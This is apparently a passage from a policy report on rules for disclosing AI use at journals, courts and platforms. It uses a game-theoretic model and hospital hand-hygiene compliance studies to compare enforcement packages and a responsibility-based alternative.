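In the model, platforms also have less reason to enforce disclosure as AI improves. When AI-assisted work is worth only slightly more than human work, the most profitable penalty is just high enough to stop all concealment. As the gap grows, the platform earns more by tolerating some concealment, and eventually by dropping the penalty. Suppose the platform takes a 30% commission, human work costs 0.5 to produce and AI saves a fifth of that. With b = 0.6 and k = 0.8, the platform starts to tolerate concealment when AI-assisted work is worth 1.3 times as much as human work, and drops the penalty when it is worth about 2.25 times as much.

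The reason is that the platform earns a share of the revenue, and audiences think less of valuable work once they learn AI helped produce it. For the same reason, a more accurate detector eventually reduces the platform's profit. A court or a medical journal has other aims, so it need not relax its rule when AI-written briefs or papers become more persuasive. A newspaper funded by advertising is more like the platform in the model, and may lose interest in enforcement as its AI tools improve.

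The model assumes that everyone weighs the personal gains and risks of disclosing, but some people disclose because they think it is right. They may only need to be asked clearly whether they used AI. The model's numbers are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting a disclosure rate.

### How long the gains in hospitals lasted

The Geneva programme on which WHO based its campaign steadily raised compliance, from 48% in 1994 to 66% in 1997, according to *Effectiveness of a hospital-wide programme to improve compliance with hand hygiene* (2000). These figures come from seven surveys covering more than 20,000 opportunities for hand hygiene. Staff washed with soap about as often as before, so the improvement came from hand rub, whose use rose from 3.5 litres per 1,000 patient-days in 1993 to 15.4 litres in 1998. The share of patients with a hospital infection fell from 16.9% to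 9.9%, which suggests that staff were not cleaning their hands just because they were being observed, although the study had no comparison group.

A bottle of hand rub beside the bed still works after people stop noticing the posters. But doctors' compliance remained poor, even though the bottles were as close to them as to other staff. The programme was still running at the last survey, so these figures don't show what would have happened without it. When the same hospital later tested enhanced feedback, compliance on its wards started at about 65%, so the earlier gain had apparently lasted but compliance had not risen much further.

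Australia has run a national programme for longer. Recorded compliance rose from 64% in 2009 to 84% in 2017, while the number of participating hospitals grew from 105 to 937. The latest national rate is 86.8%, against a benchmark of 80%, according to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Action saves lives* (2026). *The Australian National Hand Hygiene Initiative* (Gould, Moralejo and colleagues, 2018) points out that Australia made the programme part of hospital accreditation and trained its auditors to a common standard. It contrasts this with large campaigns elsewhere that left the details to local staff, whose methods may "drift" over time.

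The national average includes some weak results. *Doctor, do you have a moment?* found that most hospitals and medical staff were below the national threshold after four years of auditing. Doctors' compliance was still 76% in the audit that ended in March 2023, when the public hospital average was 86% (AIHW's *Hand hygiene*). Emergency departments remain below 80%.

These figures also come from human auditors, whose presence can raise compliance considerably. Infection rates would be a useful check, but the evidence linking them to compliance is conflicting. Gould and colleagues highlight a 15% fall in one type of bloodstream infection for every 10% increase in compliance, while *Doctor, do you have a moment?* found little effect on the same infections.

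Australia has reduced its auditing of hand hygiene. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Observed hand hygiene moments* (2026) explains that one of the three yearly audits became voluntary in April 2023, and that the Commission stopped publishing its results in April 2025. The recorded compliance rate has not fallen, which is encouraging for institutions that can't check constantly, but an audit can't show how staff behave between audits.

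Hospitals elsewhere have had mixed results over several years. In a Hong Kong hospital that kept adding new measures, compliance rose from 22% in 2006 to 78.6% in 2012 (*Impact of the implementation of the WHO hand hygiene promotion strategy*). An Italian campaign raised compliance from 40% to 63% in 65 hospitals. *Determinants of success and sustainability of the WHO multimodal hand hygiene promotion* reports that this level appeared to hold six years later, but the follow-up used a self-assessment form and covered only 48 of the hospitals. In *Multifaceted interventions for healthcare-associated infections and rational use of antibiotics*, compliance fell from 62.9% in the two years after an intervention to 51% about five years later, and from 62% to 38% in the children's intensive care unit.

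### What happened after the COVID-19 peak

The pandemic temporarily gave hospital staff a strong personal reason to clean their hands. Electronic systems recorded the effect, without an observer in the room, at a Chicago hospital (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hand washing temporarily spiked during pandemic, Chicago hospital finds*) and in 56 Canadian hospital units (Williams, Muller and colleagues, 2021, *Sustainability of Improvements to Hand Hygiene Performance Throughout the COVID-19 Pandemic*). Covert observers measured compliance in Brazilian intensive care units (de Morais, Saalfeld and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the COVID-19 legacy on hand hygiene*) and at a hospital in Wuhan (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Hand hygiene after the COVID-19 pandemic*).

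| Place | Before the pandemic | High point | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 54.5% | 75.5% | Back to the earlier level after four months |
| Ontario | Just under 51% | Almost 80% | 49% |
| Southern Brazil | 61% | 87.8% in one quarter of 2022 | 66% on average, 2021 to 2024 |
| Wuhan | Not measured | 90.3% under strict controls | 82.6% after they ended |

Compliance fell in all four places, though Brazil and Wuhan may have kept part of the gain. The Brazilian average includes the peak, however, and compliance there was 53.7% in one quarter of 2024, below the pre-pandemic level. In Ontario, later waves of infection barely raised compliance. Williams and colleagues suggest that staff had become less anxious about catching the virus. They then had less to gain from cleaning their hands, and many went back to their old behaviour.

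The Ontario units received weekly compliance figures throughout, so feedback alone did not preserve the gain. Staff discussed the figures only irregularly because they were busy with the pandemic. Williams and colleagues conclude that monitoring must be part of improvement work led by the unit itself. This is plausible, but their study did not test it.

Education didn't preserve the gain on a surgical ward in Warsaw either. Waligóra, Tobolewska-Kielar and Kielar (2026), in *Changes in Alcohol-Based Handrub Usage Among Hospital Staff*, report that use of hand rub rose from 40 millilitres per patient-day in 2019 to 320 in 2020, then fell to 40.5 by 2024. The hospital kept its bedside dispensers, posters and yearly training with a test, but did not observe staff or give them feedback, which Waligóra and colleagues consider the critical gap. They contrast Warsaw with a Finnish hospital where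 nurses observed colleagues and gave them immediate feedback, and where the improvement held over six years.

The Warsaw figures support this explanation only weakly. Hand rub use across the whole hospital, which also had no monitoring, rose from 36.4 to 49.6 millilitres between 2022 and 2024, and neither this trend nor the ward's was statistically significant. Still, the ward's experience is a warning to journals that plan to rely on guidance pages and an annual webinar, because authors can know the rule well and not follow it.

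A scandal could have a similar effect on disclosure. After a famous retraction, authors may briefly fear exposure and disclose more, but their disclosure will probably fall again if journals still check as rarely as before.

### Three packages compared

An institution could publish a rule and do nothing else, or it could add detectors and penalties. A third option is to require authors to answer a question about AI use, check their records at random, protect people who disclose, penalize false denials, give feedback to groups, and have leaders disclose first.

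The combined package is an inference from the model and from separate studies of its parts. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| | Rule alone | Rule with detectors and penalties | Combined package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure | Close to zero | High for unedited AI text, low if people disguise it | Low but steady |
| Cost of disclosing | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower with editors, perhaps lower with readers |
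| Risk to innocent authors | Very low | High unless staff verify each flag | Low, if missing records don't count as guilt |
| When attention fades | Only people with their own reasons still disclose | Disclosure lasts while detection keeps up | Disclosure lasts while the checks continue |

A rule alone gives hardly anyone a selfish reason to disclose. With a 2% chance of exposure and no penalty, the threshold in the model is above 0.99, so disclosing is in people's interest only if it would reduce their work's value by less than 1%. This is roughly consistent with the low disclosure rates at journals with such rules.

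Detectors and penalties look much better in the model, where a 60% chance of detection and a penalty of 0.67 make everyone disclose. In practice, an editor who needs proof will act on only some of a detector's flags, so the chance of a penalty might be closer to 10% than 60%. The journal may also have to keep replacing its detector as people learn to disguise AI text.

In the combined package, each measure has a separate purpose:

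- The required question reaches people who forget, and forces anyone who wants to conceal AI use to lie about it.
- Record checks keep the chance of exposure above zero and give accused authors a fair hearing.
- Protection reduces what people lose by disclosing.
- Penalties for false denial make lying more expensive without making honesty more expensive.
- Group feedback and the example of leaders make disclosure look normal.

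Suppose a journal's checks give a 10% chance of exposure. If an author keeps 95% of her paper's value when she discloses, a penalty of 0.26 times that value is enough, so rejecting the paper would be more than sufficient. If she keeps only 80%, the penalty must be 1.64. With exposure and rejection together, she would lose the paper, which accounts for 0.64 of that. The remaining 1.00 is the value of another paper, so the journal would also need something like a one-year ban on her submissions.

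The package therefore depends most on protection, which has the weakest evidence. The evidence is especially weak on whether printing a statement in every paper would reduce the trust penalty. Group feedback matters less, since it added only a few percentage points to compliance in hospital trials.

Leaders' example could matter more if people lose less by disclosing when others disclose too. Suppose authors who disclose keep 75% of their papers' value when disclosure is rare and 95% when it is common. If authors who stay silent have a 10% chance of being exposed and losing the paper to retraction, they keep 90% on average. Both silence and disclosure are then stable, because each author does better by doing what most others do. A short campaign could therefore have a lasting effect if it moved a field from silence to disclosure. This would work only if the trust penalty shrinks as disclosure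 spreads, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The checks must also continue. Compliance fell when hospitals withdrew electronic badges, and authors would probably notice when audits stopped. A journal with 10,000 manuscripts a year could check 500 of them. At an hour each, that would take about a third of one person's working year, which a large journal could sustain indefinitely. Smaller journals could share an auditor.

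Australia's experience suggests making the checks a condition of something institutions already need. A research funder, for example, could pay only journals that publish an audited compliance rate every year. In *WHO Global Research Agenda for Hand Hygiene Improvement in Health Care*, 91% of the experts agreed that laws and policies are important for sustaining changes to the system. This is expert opinion rather than a measured effect, but it fits the Australian results.

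A publisher could test stability by introducing the combined package at 20 randomly chosen journals and only a required question at 20 others, with the same publicity. After a year, it would stop the publicity everywhere but keep the forms and checks. Because only half the journals would have audits, it would then compare the two groups fairly by surveying authors anonymously at all 40. The results two years later would matter more than those during the campaign.

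### Replacing disclosure with responsibility

This effort may be misdirected, because if nearly everyone uses AI, readers learn almost nothing from a statement that an author used it. They mainly want to know whether the content is sound and who will answer for it. An institution could therefore drop disclosure and hold people responsible for everything they sign. New York's courts have largely taken this approach with Part 161, their rule on AI in court papers.

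This view has advantages. Nobody suffers a trust penalty, so nobody has a reason to lie about using AI. Errors are also easier to prove than hidden AI use, and the institution no longer has to decide whether a grammar checker counts as AI.

*When disclosure rules are not enough*, published in October 2026, provides the best theoretical support. It argues that responsible authors need "authorial warrant", the ability to understand, justify and defend each claim in their own part of a paper. A disclosure doesn't show whether they have it. Two scientists could write the same statement that a chatbot helped them find literature, even if only one of them can defend her selection. She read every source, judged it herself and searched elsewhere for what the chatbot missed, while the other scientist let the chatbot's list determine which evidence counted.

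The article distinguishes routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, from cognitive delegation, in which the AI's output becomes a basis for choosing a hypothesis, method or interpretation. Cognitive delegation is acceptable if the author evaluates the output suitably, for example by testing code or considering other interpretations. The article suggests that supervisors and examiners should question researchers about their reasoning without AI present. If a journal wants a declaration about responsibility, authors could confirm that they followed sound practices instead of listing their tools.

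But the article still recommends that authors disclose AI use that matters to the method. It also concedes that someone who would lie about using AI could just as easily lie about following good practice, and that nobody has tested its proposals. Responsibility is therefore hard to observe too. An editor can't see whether an author understands a claim any more than she can see whether a chatbot wrote it, and she can't interview authors about 10,000 manuscripts.

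Responsibility also takes effect mostly after someone has found an error, whereas disclosure can help people find it. A reviewer who knows that a model generated part of a data set can test that part first. Similarly, hospitals are responsible for the infections they cause but still monitor hand hygiene, because they can rarely trace an infection to one missed cleaning. Authors and lawyers were already responsible for their work before AI, but this has not prevented thousands of filings with invented material.

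Saying only that AI was used becomes less informative as more scientists use it, but saying what it was used for can still help readers. For example, 95% of scientists might use AI while only 5% let it generate data or propose the main hypothesis, and readers would want to know which ones. *When disclosure rules are not enough* describes a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini that would make disclosure mandatory only for intentional and substantial use, such as producing evidence or analysis that affects the conclusions. Disclosure would be optional for editing and unnecessary for incidental uses such as suggested phrases.

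Narrowing the duty in this way means accepting much of the argument for responsibility. Journals could stop asking about polishing, which accounts for most disclosures today. Courts can reasonably rely on certification where anyone can check the citations. Disclosure remains useful where readers can't easily verify the content, as with an analysis of private data, or where they care who wrote it, as with a personal column or a letter of recommendation. A narrower rule would also make record checks more important, since detectors are least useful when most AI text is exempt.
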